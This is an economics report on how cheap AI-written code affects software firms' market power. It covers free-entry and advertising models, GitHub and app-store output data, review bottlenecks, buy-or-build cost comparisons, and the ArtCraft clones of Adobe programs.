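# Which sources of market power survive when AI makes software nearly free

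## Market power in software and what cheaper code changes

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above its costs for a long time without losing its customers to rivals. It is a main subject of industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete, and is usually central to antitrust cases, as White notes in *Market Power*, a handbook chapter on how it arises and how to measure it. Market power can come from many sources, including a licence that others cannot get, a well-known brand, a chain of warehouses, or customers who would find it hard to leave. Software firms have also drawn it from their code. A program that took two hundred engineers five years to write protected its owner because a rival needed similar labour and time to match it.

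Coding agents are AI systems that plan, write, test and revise software over many steps. Since early 2025, agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have sharply cut the cost of that work. Rivals can now enter markets that only the code kept them out of, but cheaper code may change little where there are other barriers, and may even help the leading firms.

A product's markup is its price relative to the cost of supplying one more unit. Market concentration is how much of a market's sales go to a few firms. Economists measure it by the share of the largest firm or firms, or by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Entry cost is what a new firm must spend before its first sale. The cost is sunk if the firm cannot recover it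 on leaving the market. Money spent on a failed advertising campaign is sunk, for example, whereas the firm can resell an office building.

Concentration and markups do not always move together. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) found that from 2019 to 2025, markups grew faster in US industries where firms' hiring for AI skills grew faster. They found no reliable link between growth in AI hiring and the top firm's share or the HHI.

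### What a software firm spends its money on

Software is expensive to develop, but the development cost hardly depends on the number of users, and each additional copy costs almost nothing. A vendor with 1,000 customers can spread a $10 million development bill across them at $10,000 each, while a customer who builds the same program alone pays the full $10 million.

*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that vendors can still spread development costs over many customers, but that coding agents make this advantage matter less. If the cost of writing a program falls from $10 million to $100,000, a vendor with 1,000 customers spends $100 per customer, and a company that builds its own still spends a thousand times as much. But the difference shrinks from nearly $10 million to less than $100,000, which a large company may gladly pay for a tool that does exactly what it wants.

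The same cost pattern makes the markup a poor guide to market power in software. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, had revenue of $41.5 billion in the year to January 31, 2026, and spent $9.3 billion on delivering its products. Its markup is about 4.5 on the measure that Firooz and colleagues use, sales divided by the cost of goods sold. Yet after paying its engineers, sales staff and administrators, the company kept only 20 percent of its revenue as operating income. Most of the apparent markup pays for developing the software and finding buyers. The full breakdown, from Salesforce's *FY26 Annual Report* (2026), follows.

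| Item | $ billion | Share of revenue | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 9.3 | 22.3% | Data centres, customer support, other firms' technology, consultants who help customers adopt the product |
| Research and development | 6.0 | 14.4% | Engineering staff |
| Sales and marketing | 14.3 | 34.5% | Sales staff, commissions, payments to partners, advertising, events |
| General and administrative | 3.0 | 7.2% | Finance, legal and audit staff |
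| Restructuring | 0.6 | 1.4% | Severance, closing offices and data centres |
| Operating income | 8.3 | 20.1% | |

Cheaper code most directly affects the 14.4 percent. Salesforce's cost of revenue also includes $692 million of write-offs on developed technology and similar assets from acquired companies, which brings code to about 16 percent of revenue. A rival that got all of this code for free but otherwise operated like Salesforce would still spend more than 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on running, selling, supporting and administering the product. These figures come from one mature vendor. Start-ups typically spend a much larger share of their early money on building the product, so code is a larger part of the cost of entering a market than these figures suggest.

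Writing code is also only one part of having a program that works. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, list what a customer would have to pay to replace a purchased program with its own:

- writing the program, including the AI charges for doing so
- verifying that it does what it should
- moving data and work over to it
- hosting it, month after month
- maintaining it
- the expected cost of its failing

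The costs of buying software are the subscription, the work of integrating and administering the product, and being tied to its vendor. Malo and colleagues list these costs and those of building the software in-house, but estimate neither total. More capable agents clearly lower the cost of generating code, but Malo and colleagues consider it an open empirical question whether such agents also lower the costs of verification, maintenance and failure. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cautions that a firm's savings on generating code may go back into checking, integration, bug fixing and long-term maintenance.

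Customers need to replace only the features they use. An organisation that pays for a professional image editor just to crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files can do without its several hundred other features.

AI can also raise the cost of serving each additional user. A program that calls an AI model whenever someone uses it incurs computing and energy costs each time, so an extra user no longer costs next to nothing. But Malo and colleagues point out that software written by AI need not use AI when it runs, and that a screen recorder built by an agent costs no more to operate than one built by a person.

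### The free-entry model

Economists have a standard way to derive market power from entry costs. *Changing Industry Structure* (Duvall and Ford, 2001), which covers telephone and broadcasting markets, sets out a simple version. Firms first decide whether to enter a market, at a sunk cost of F each. The N firms that enter are identical and compete to sell the same product, which costs each of them c per unit to supply.

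1. Customers as a group spend a fixed sum S on the product whatever its price p, so they buy Q = S/p units. Economists call this unit-elastic demand, because a 1 percent rise in price cuts the quantity by about 1 percent.
2. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking the others' quantities as given. This is Cournot competition, after the French economist who proposed it in 1838. One more unit brings in p but also pushes down the price of everything the firm already sells. With this demand curve the loss comes to p/N, so the firm expands until p − p/N = c.
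3. Rearranging gives p = cN/(N − 1). The margin over price, (p − c)/p, is therefore 1/N.
4. Each firm has revenue of S/N and keeps 1/N of it, so it earns S/N² before entry cost.
5. Newcomers arrive for as long as S/N² is greater than F. They stop when the two are equal, which happens at N = √(S/F).

Take an industry with revenue of $1 billion and a product that costs $90 a unit to supply.

| Entry cost F | Firms N | Margin over price | HHI | Price |
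|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | 10% | 1,000 | $100.00 |
| $2.5 million | 20 | 5% | 500 | $94.74 |
| $100,000 | 100 | 1% | 100 | $90.91 |

The number of firms varies with the inverse square root of entry cost, so entry cost has to fall by three quarters to double that number. A 99 percent fall takes the industry from ten firms to a hundred, cuts the margin by nine tenths and lowers prices by about 9 percent. Each of the original ten firms spent $10 million to enter, expecting to earn it back, and now earns $100,000.

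This is the simplest form of the argument for expecting AI to dissolve the market power of software companies, but it treats all of F as code. If entry cost splits between engineering and selling as Salesforce's own spending does, about 29 percent to 71 percent, free code would cut F from $10 million to about $7.1 million and raise N from 10 to 11.9. The market would have room for one more firm, and the margin would fall to about 9 percent. The split is crude and probably unfair to start-ups, for the reason given above, but the two results are so far apart that most of the dispute about cheap code is about what else is in F.

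### Why rivals may still stay away

Even if F consisted entirely of the cost of code, cheaper code might not bring in more firms. The model assumes fairly mild competition. If firms with identical products compete only on price (Bertrand competition), two are enough to push the price down to c, since each can take the whole market by slightly undercutting the other. Neither then recovers its entry cost, however small. A firm that expects this will not enter a market that already has a seller, so, as Duvall and Ford show, a single firm enters and charges the monopoly price. Perfect clones of one program, which cost almost nothing to supply, come about as close to this case as real products can. Low entry cost may therefore attract fewer firms than the table shows, unless entrants differentiate their products.

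There is a well-known reply to this, the theory of contestable markets, according to which a monopolist behaves itself if rivals can enter and leave freely. Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, lists what the theory requires:

- Nobody needs a licence to enter.
- Customers move at once, while the incumbent takes time to change its price.
- The entrant has the same technology and the same costs.
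- Customers see the two products as perfect substitutes and can switch for nothing.
- The entrant recovers its whole investment when it leaves.

Cheap code largely meets the condition on technology, and it makes the investment so small that recovering it hardly matters. But cheap code alone does not give an entrant a licence or customers who are willing to switch.

The United States tried something like this with airlines in the late 1970s, when it stopped requiring official permission to serve a route. After an early period of turbulence, incumbents kept entrants out of their hubs and stayed profitable, by Polo's account. The theory had seemed to fit, because airlines could lease aircraft or move them between routes, and airports supplied check-in and handling for a fee. But incumbents kept the best take-off and landing slots under grandfather rights and reorganised their routes around hubs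 where they were strong. Their advantage came from their passengers and slots, since aircraft had become easy to get.

Another difficulty is that firms can change what it costs to compete. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) builds a theory of market concentration on this point. Technology or law sets some sunk costs, such as the cost of the smallest workable factory or a licence fee, and economists call these exogenous. Endogenous sunk costs are those that firms choose to take on to get ahead of one another, such as spending on advertising or on research to improve quality. When exogenous costs fall, firms can put the money they save into endogenous ones.

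Polo illustrates this with a small model by Richard Schmalensee. The price is fixed, and firms compete for market share through advertising. A firm that spends A gets a market share equal to A^γ divided by the sum of that term over all firms, where γ measures how readily customers respond to advertising. If G is the industry's total margin, meaning price less supply cost, summed over all sales, each of N equal firms spends Gγ(N − 1)/N² in equilibrium.

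Some numbers make the result easier to see. Let G be $1 billion and γ be 1.25.

- With four firms, each gets a margin of $250 million and spends $234 million of it on advertising. About $16 million is left, which covers an entry cost of $10 million.
- With five firms, each gets $200 million and spends all $200 million on advertising. Nothing is left to pay for entry.

So four firms enter, and four still enter if the entry cost falls from $10 million to $100,000, because a fifth would have too little left after advertising to cover even that. If entry is free, there is room for five firms but never six. In general, the maximum number of firms is γ/(γ − 1) when γ is between 1 and 2. If γ is 1 or less, meaning that customers respond little to advertising, there is no maximum, and cheaper entry brings in more and more firms, much as the free-entry model predicts. How far cheap code fragments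 a market therefore depends on how strongly its customers respond to advertising.

AI agents make software features cheaper to build, but in Sutton's framework, as Duvall and Ford present it, cheaper quality does not end competition on features, because firms buy more of it. Duvall and Ford define a firm's fixed spending as a set-up cost plus the cost of quality. As quality rises, the percentage increase in spending that buys another 1 percent of quality tends towards a constant. That constant depends on how fast returns to extra spending diminish, not on the set-up cost or the unit price of quality. Duvall and Ford also find that when set-up costs are small next to the cost of quality, a market can become more concentrated as it grows. Software fits this description rather well. Better software costs more to write but hardly more to supply, and Polo cites an earlier result by Avner Shaked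 and Sutton that in such industries price competition squeezes out the lower-quality products and leaves only a few firms.

Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, compared markets with and without heavy spending on advertising or research. The lowest concentration they observed was lower in markets without such spending, where sunk costs were exogenous, and it also fell faster as those markets grew. Their results supported most of Sutton's predictions across industries, though they predate today's AI by decades.

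The evidence on software in the age of coding agents is thinner. Salesforce raised its research and development spending by $500 million in its latest fiscal year and expects to keep it at about the same share of revenue, while it looks to AI to reduce the shares spent on selling and administration. If agents are lowering its engineering costs, the company evidently plans to spend the savings on more product, as Sutton's theory would predict. But this is one firm's forecast, and Salesforce has an interest in appearing to make heavy use of AI.

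### Where the profit goes when copying is easy

Sutton's theory is about how many firms survive, while David Teece studied which firms profit. *Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986) explains why firms that invent something often earn little from it, even as imitators, customers and other companies in the industry do well. Teece argued that when imitation is easy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets. These are the things a product needs in order to earn money, apart from the product itself, such as distribution, service, a licence or a warehouse. An inventor who lacks them has to rent them from a company that knows how badly the inventor needs them, or see that company copy the invention.

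A companion article, *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, attributes the typical failure to the innovator not having built or secured capacity in an activity such as manufacturing. The framework has two other parts. One is the appropriability regime, Teece's name for how well the nature of a technology and the law together protect an innovator from copying. The other is the dominant design. Once an industry settles on what the product should look like, firms compete more on price and complementary assets and less on the idea.

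Coding agents weaken the appropriability regime for software by making programs easier to imitate. Copyright forbids copying a program's text, but it has never stopped a rival from writing another program that does the same job. The main obstacle used to be the labour involved. Teece's argument implies that profit should shift from people who write software to people who own whatever else the software needs. This can favour the incumbent. If a start-up launches a new tool for sales teams, a large vendor can now build its own version in a few weeks, and it already has thousands of sales teams under contract and staff who call on them. Ten years ago, the start-up might have had a two-year lead in which to build a sales force.

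Salesforce's accounts give a rough idea of how much it pays for technology, compared with brands and customer relationships, when it buys other companies. After an acquisition, accountants divide the price among the assets acquired and write each of them off over a number of years. In its latest fiscal year Salesforce wrote off $692 million for developed technology and similar assets, and $995 million for trade names, customer lists, customer relationships and similar assets. Two years earlier the technology write-off was larger, so the comparison depends on which companies Salesforce has bought recently and how fast accountants expect each asset to lose value. Even so, Salesforce pays a great deal for assets that coding agents cannot write.

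Customers also own complementary assets. A hospital or an insurer knows its own work, holds its own data and can tell when an answer is wrong, and Malo and colleagues argue that a buyer needs these things to direct an agent and check the result. If such customers build their own software, or threaten to when the contract comes up for renewal, they capture part of the vendor's profit even if no rival vendor appears. Teece listed customers among the beneficiaries of innovation in 1986.

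### The free-copy test

These arguments suggest testing any source of market power in software by asking whether a rival with a perfect free copy of the code could take the incumbent's customers.

If a competitor obtained the complete, working source code of Salesforce's products, the legal right to use it and engineers who understood it, it could offer every feature that Salesforce offers. But it would have no customer records, no sales staff and no security audits. Companies that run their sales on Salesforce have also connected it to their accounting and email systems and trained their people on it. A lower price might attract some small customers, but most large ones would want to know what switching would cost and who would help them if something went wrong. Salesforce is protected by what the competitor lacks, not by its code.

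Suppose the product is a tool for merging PDF files that stores no data and doesn't connect to other software. A customer can try a substitute in a minute, so a rival with a free copy could take the customers very quickly if they heard of it.

Asking whether a rival with a perfect copy of a program would win the owner's customers gives a more reliable answer when the answer is no. Coding agents give a rival much less than a perfect copy. They produce a program that does roughly the same things but has its own faults, and the rival must still check and maintain it. If a perfect copy would not win the customers, the imperfect one will not either. If a perfect copy would win them, the owner's position is vulnerable, but how soon it weakens depends on how good the real copies are.

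Even when a free copy of a vendor's software would not be enough for a rival to win its customers, cheap code can help the rival get what it lacks. For example, customers may stay with a vendor because moving ten years of records to another system would take a team of consultants six months. An agent that writes the conversion programs and checks each record might do the job in a week, leaving the customers free to switch.

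## What AI coding tools have done to software output

How much cheap code can weaken market power depends on how cheap it has become. Malo and colleagues report that the cheapest AI run to solve at least 60 percent of the Aider benchmark, a fixed set of 225 programming exercises, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025, a 39-fold fall in eight months. AI agents also take on much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Its estimate is 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 17 hours for a model from April 2026, though 17 hours is beyond the range that METR can measure reliably.

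A firm entering a market needs a program that works, keeps working and has users. The number of such programs has grown far less than the amount of code.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store, share and review code. It uses usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and public records to identify when each developer started using each of three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and return a finished set of changes.

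People often take up a new tool when they are busy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore used a matched event study. They paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same time one year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared how the two developers' weekly output changed. As a check, they repeated the analysis for two products without AI. The paid subscription GitHub Pro had no lasting effect, while Docker, a packaging tool that may itself save time, raised activity by 23 percent.

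On GitHub, developers save related changes as a commit, then open a pull request asking colleagues to review and accept them. Each project has its own repository, and a release is a packaged version of the project that people can use. The table gives the increase in a developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
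|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues put the cumulative effects at about 180 percent for commits, 50 percent for projects and 30 percent for releases. The release figure is the least certain because most developers rarely or never publish releases, so it comes from a much smaller group. Among the interactive agents, only Claude Code clearly raised releases, by 29 percent, while the effects of Copilot's agent and Codex were close to zero.

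Demirer and colleagues did not measure developers' hours, but if those hours stayed the same, each line of code took 94 percent less time and each release 23 percent less. In the free-entry model, cutting entry cost by 94 percent raises the number of firms in an industry from ten to about 42, while cutting it by 23 percent raises the number to about 11. Both percentages are rough guides to what an entrant saves, since AI tends to write wordier code than people do and a release may be only a small update to an existing program, but the saving per release is much closer.

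### Weak links

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which the scarcest input limits the whole. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort. A pull request, for example, takes commits and time to review them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. When σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is above one, enough code could largely make up for missing review.

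Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while the effort available at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then grows by the factor

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output initially rises when it receives 1 percent more from the stage before. Demirer and colleagues found that a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25 best fit the autocomplete results. This σ makes ρ equal to −3.

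Take a team that reviews and accepts 100 changes a week, and keep its reviewers' hours fixed.

- With twice as much code, it accepts 143 changes.
- With four times as much, it accepts 156.
- With ten times as much, it accepts 159.
- With unlimited code, it still accepts 159.

The gain shrinks at each later stage. With the same two values, unlimited free code would raise the number of files by 59 percent, commits by 32 percent, pull requests by 20 percent, projects by 14 percent and releases by 9 percent. Autocomplete, which only helps with typing, raised releases by 10 percent, so under this model even a perfect version would not have raised them more.

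Interactive agents raised files, commits and pull requests by about three times as much as Demirer and colleagues' model allows from a tool that only writes code. Autonomous agents raised commits by about as much as the model predicts, but pull requests by far more. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help directly at stages after the writing of code. They call the model highly stylised. It uses the same two values at every stage and does not let developers shift time saved on writing code to reviewing it.

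### More software, about the same use

The rise in output is large enough to show up in software-wide totals. Programmers publish reusable code, called packages, in public registries. On PyPI, the Python registry, growth in new packages had slowed to 1 percent a year between late 2022 and early 2025, by Malo and colleagues' count, and then rose to 23 percent. On crates.io, the Rust registry, growth rose from 19 to 123 percent. The number of new public repositories on GitHub rose by 67 percent in twelve months. In September 2026 Malo and colleagues found 16.46 million public commits that credit an AI tool, about 20 times as many as a year earlier. Crediting the tool is optional, so the true number is probably higher, though copied repositories inflate the count.

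These series cannot prove that agents caused the growth. Spam and changes in registry rules may have contributed, and the best-fitting date for a break in growth differs across registries. But the timing matches, and Demirer and colleagues found that accepted pull requests accelerated more than new repositories across GitHub, as they would expect if agents were the cause.

App store data show whether people use the extra software. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four stores. For three of them, they also measured how much people used each month's new apps in the apps' first three months, based on ratings for Apple's store and downloads for Google's and Chrome's.

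| Store | New apps per month | Total early use of new apps | Share of new apps with almost no audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | From 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 | Flat | From 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | From 42,000 to about 60,000, after years of decline | Flat | Up slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | From 5,000 to about 13,000 | Falling, as before | From 18% to 31% |

Releases of new software did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought consumers little benefit, either as hits or as a long tail of niche products. The data don't show whether the new apps are worse or people with limited attention have not found them. App stores also don't cover the software that companies buy or write for their own use.

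### A company that doubled its output

Finding users is less of an obstacle inside a company, so the stages in between are easier to see. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its technology chief set a target of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer, and the company reached it in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The pull requests also got larger, and a growing share were new features and bug fixes, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting up their work.

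He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at the same time in early 2026, and they cannot say how much of it was caused by AI. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. This favours entrants, who start with new code, over incumbents that must maintain twenty years of it. Newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may account for part of the difference.

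Reviewing became the hard part. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company kept up by having people review less:

- The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent.
- The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent.
- The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent.

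Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the share of changes undone would not reveal defects that build up slowly or code that is hard to maintain.

Although AI got cheaper, the company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The monthly amount is still small next to an engineer's salary, but it shows that spending on code can rise while the price of a fixed task falls.

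### Whether the gap will close

The gap between code and finished software could last if people still have to decide what to build, check it and take responsibility for it. It could also close as agents take over one stage after another.

Agents have already moved from typing code to opening pull requests, and their effects have grown as models have improved. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, and found that the effect on their commits jumped after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. There was no such rise among early users of Copilot's autocomplete, whose model did not change in the months after they adopted it. A study by He and colleagues did not find that AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after new models came out, but by then few non-users were left for comparison. The output data of Demirer and colleagues end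 in March 2026, so they largely miss the models that followed.

Early trials are an even poorer guide to current tools. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a second experiment, which began that August, returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals include zero (METR 2026). METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

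Figures from AI companies suggest much larger gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this rules out a strict human bottleneck, because if researchers had spent half their time coding and needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most have doubled their output of both. Kwa estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 or more and a rise in a researcher's effective output of about 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagree. This elasticity is not directly comparable with Demirer and colleagues' 0.25 because Kwa's model lets people move their time from coding to other work. The estimate also depends on the extra code being useful, and Kwa notes that some of it may be padding or tools that nobody would have bothered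 to write by hand.

The research group Epoch AI had AI judges estimate how long each change to the code of OpenAI's Codex agent would have taken without AI. By these estimates, on 8 percent of the main contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026, one person's changes would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because people would have built less without AI.

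Among the later stages of development, AI has gone furthest into code review, but mostly as an assistant. Only 1 percent of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) had never used AI in review. Between 39 and 46 percent had it draft comments that they checked, and 13 to 23 percent let it comment on its own. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without traces of AI, but fewer than 30 percent of those from developers who run fleets of agents. In early 2024, people reviewed about 50 percent of those same developers' pull requests, so their code was already reviewed less often before agents arrived.

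Firms can evidently get past the review bottleneck by accepting less human checking, which may be fine for a tool that merges PDF files. For payroll or hospital records, mistakes may be serious enough to keep people in the process even if agents review quite well, and then the weak-link limit on output remains.

There is less evidence that AI tools reduce the work that comes after the first version. On Vibe Code Bench, agents build web applications from short descriptions in up to five hours. Recent models score between 86 and 92 percent on tests of the finished functions, which is close to a usable first version. But Malo and colleagues point out that the benchmark supplies a prepared environment and leaves out security, integration and continued operation. They also cite work by Ren and colleagues, who found that agents still struggle to configure and connect the parts of large business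 systems, and an earlier study by He and others of projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. Development in those projects sped up at first, but the code became more complex and stayed that way, which makes it more expensive to maintain.

Better agents will probably narrow the gap between writing a program and releasing it, perhaps quickly for small, self-contained products. They won't necessarily increase the use of new apps, which has stayed flat, because a better coding agent does not by itself give anyone a reason to try another app. Demirer and colleagues had little more than a year of data since agents arrived, and people can take longer than that to discover new software. If this lag explains the flat use, total use of new apps should start to rise over the next few years.

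## Products whose main protection is their code

Some software vendors sell little beyond their products' features. A screen recorder or a PDF editor holds no records that its customers would miss, needs no licence from a regulator, and doesn't become more useful as more people use it, so a rival with a free copy of the code could win those customers. If cheap code removes market power anywhere, it should do so for these products. Their vendors can lose customers to rivals that copy the product and sell it for less or give it away, or because customers build the functions they need themselves.

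Game developers already complain about copying. 404 Media's *AI made cloning games easier than ever* covers AI-made clones of a game idea by the developer Holmér, and the worry that a stranger will finish and sell a game before the person who thought of it. Lucas Pope, who made *Papers, Please*, is uncomfortable sharing much of his current work for a similar reason. People cloned games before generative AI, but it took skill and time, so the original had a head start.

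A customer that builds its own software has an easier task than a rival vendor, because it needs only the functions it uses and doesn't have to sell the product. Malo and colleagues cite the software company Lucid. Its product team evaluated commercial tools for researching customer accounts, then built its own tool, Archie, around the team's data. Lucid says Archie also brought usage charges, code review, security work and doubts about maintenance.

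Rivals and customers can imitate a program without its source code. An agent that controls a mouse and keyboard can try the program's features, watch what happens and write something that behaves similarly. Other tools let agents inspect the compiled program, and some models can work from video demonstrations. A vendor might respond by withholding its technical guides or displaying a notice that tells agents not to inspect the product. Malo and colleagues found no evidence that such measures work. AI suppliers advise against letting text inside a product override the user's request, and withholding guides also makes the product harder for paying customers to learn.

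### When building beats buying

Malo and colleagues combine the costs they list for buying and for building into two sums over T months, for one customer and one task:

- Cost of buying = Σp + I + A + S
- Cost of building = B + V + M + Σ(h + m) + λF

Σ marks an item that the customer pays every month. Four terms in the cost of building depend on θ, the capability of the available agents.

| Term | Meaning | Depends on θ? |
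|---|---|---|
| p | Monthly price of the subscription | No |
| I | Integrating the product with other systems | No |
| A | Administering it | No |
| S | Being locked in to the vendor | No |
| B | Writing the program, including AI charges | Yes |
| V | Verifying it, including AI charges | Yes |
| M | Moving data and work over to it | No |
| h | Monthly hosting, and AI charges if the program uses AI when it runs | No |
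| m | Monthly maintenance | Yes |
| λF | Expected cost of failures | Yes |

Building is the better choice if its cost plus Δ is less than the cost of buying. Δ is the net value of things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust, and it can favour either side. The formula treats migration as independent of θ. This is probably too strict, because agents can also write programs that convert data.

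A hypothetical company with 200 employees uses a program that costs $30 a month per employee, and the company plans over 36 months. For simplicity, integration, lock-in and Δ are zero.

| Cost over 36 months | Buy | Build, $3,000 a month to run | Build, $4,000 a month to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $216,000 | | |
| Administration | $20,000 | | |
| Writing | | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Verification | | $40,000 | $40,000 |
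| Migration | | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Hosting and maintenance | | $108,000 | $144,000 |
| Expected failures | | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total** | **$236,000** | **$208,000** | **$244,000** |

An extra $1,000 a month for upkeep would reverse the decision. The company breaks even when upkeep costs about $3,780 a month. If the agents wrote the program for free, the break-even point would rise only to about $4,330, so an error in estimating upkeep can easily matter more than the whole cost of writing the code.

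A subscription costs more with each added seat, while the cost of building the software in-house need not rise much. If upkeep costs $3,000 a month, buying is cheaper for a company with fewer than 175 seats. Large customers, who are usually a vendor's most valuable, therefore have the most to gain from building.

A customer who can credibly threaten to build should also be able to get a discount of about 13 percent, because at $3,000 a month for upkeep, building costs the same as buying at $26.11 a seat. If writing the code were free, that price would fall to $23.33. If better agents instead halved the costs of writing, verification, maintenance and failures, building would cost $132,000 and the vendor could charge no more than $15.56, about half its original price. This assumes that maintenance accounts for $2,000 of the monthly $3,000. The limit on the vendor's price depends mainly on how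 well agents do the work that follows the first version, and the evidence on that is still thin.

Δ can outweigh all of this. If the company would pay $30,000 to have someone else answer for failures, it should keep buying at $30 a seat. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* argues that customers are most likely to build simple utilities and custom applications that give them an edge over competitors, and least likely to replace regulated or mission-critical systems.

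### ArtCraft

The best-known attempt to copy commercial software with agents began in the autumn of 2026. Brandon Thomas, a software engineer with 15 years in the industry, was tired of the cancellation fee charged by Adobe, which sells Photoshop and other design programs mainly by subscription (Leong, 2026, *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite*). He used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 to build free, open-source counterparts to seven Adobe programs under the name ArtCraft, then added others modelled on products from Microsoft, Autodesk and Avid.

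Malo and colleagues collected the public record of the first 12 applications. In 12 days the project received 11,760 commits and grew to 2.6 million lines of code, with almost 31,000 test functions. At least 61 percent of the commits credit an AI tool. The makers label nine of the applications alpha, meaning an early test version, and three pre-alpha, and they estimate how ready each one is for real work.

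| Application | Modelled on | Lines of code | Contributors | Makers' estimate of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorCraft | Adobe Illustrator | 371,000 | 88 | 62% |
| LightCraft | Adobe Lightroom | 209,000 | 97 | 61% |
| WordCraft | Microsoft Word | 155,000 | 45 | 60% |
| FilmCraft | Adobe Premiere Pro | 372,000 | 88 | 56% |
| DeckCraft | Microsoft PowerPoint | 111,000 | 15 | 55% |
| GridCraft | Microsoft Excel | 114,000 | 40 | 50% |
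| PdfCraft | Adobe Acrobat Pro | 195,000 | 149 | 49% |
| DesignCraft | Adobe InDesign | 123,000 | 33 | 47% |
| PhotoCraft | Adobe Photoshop | 443,000 | 225 | 45% |
| EffectCraft | Adobe After Effects | 320,000 | 51 | 45% |
| SoundCraft | Avid Pro Tools | 73,000 | 20 | 40% |
| CADCraft | Autodesk AutoCAD | 146,000 | 29 | 38% |

The median is 50 percent. Readiness does not rise with the amount of code. PhotoCraft, which has the most code and the most contributors, ranks near the bottom.

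ArtCraft received proposed code changes from 876 outsiders and problem reports or feature requests from 2,075, though Leong calls it the work of a lone developer. These people helped without pay, probably because ArtCraft was free and famous. A start-up charging half of Adobe's price could not count on similar help. Users downloaded the project's files 4.1 million times, but that figure includes automatic updates and is weak evidence of how many people kept using the programs.

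*Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Thomas at first projected roughly full parity with Adobe within a month, then wrote on the forum Hacker News that the project was "not anywhere close to ready". The project's roadmap at the time estimated that full parity would take another 2,300 to 4,100 hours of agent work, which twenty agents running around the clock would finish in five to nine days. But the estimate depends on how complete the list of missing work is, and many faults are found only when people use the programs.

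Popular AI (2026), in *ArtCraft review*, tested the seven Adobe counterparts and concluded that they could not yet replace Adobe for most professionals. VectorCraft handled ordinary illustration, and PhotoCraft handled basic and moderate editing. PhotoCraft struggled most with Photoshop's own file format, especially files with complicated Adobe-specific structures. EffectCraft and DesignCraft offered many familiar commands but failed at core professional tasks. The makers had themselves begun to distinguish the number of features from readiness for real work, which lowered PhotoCraft's score.

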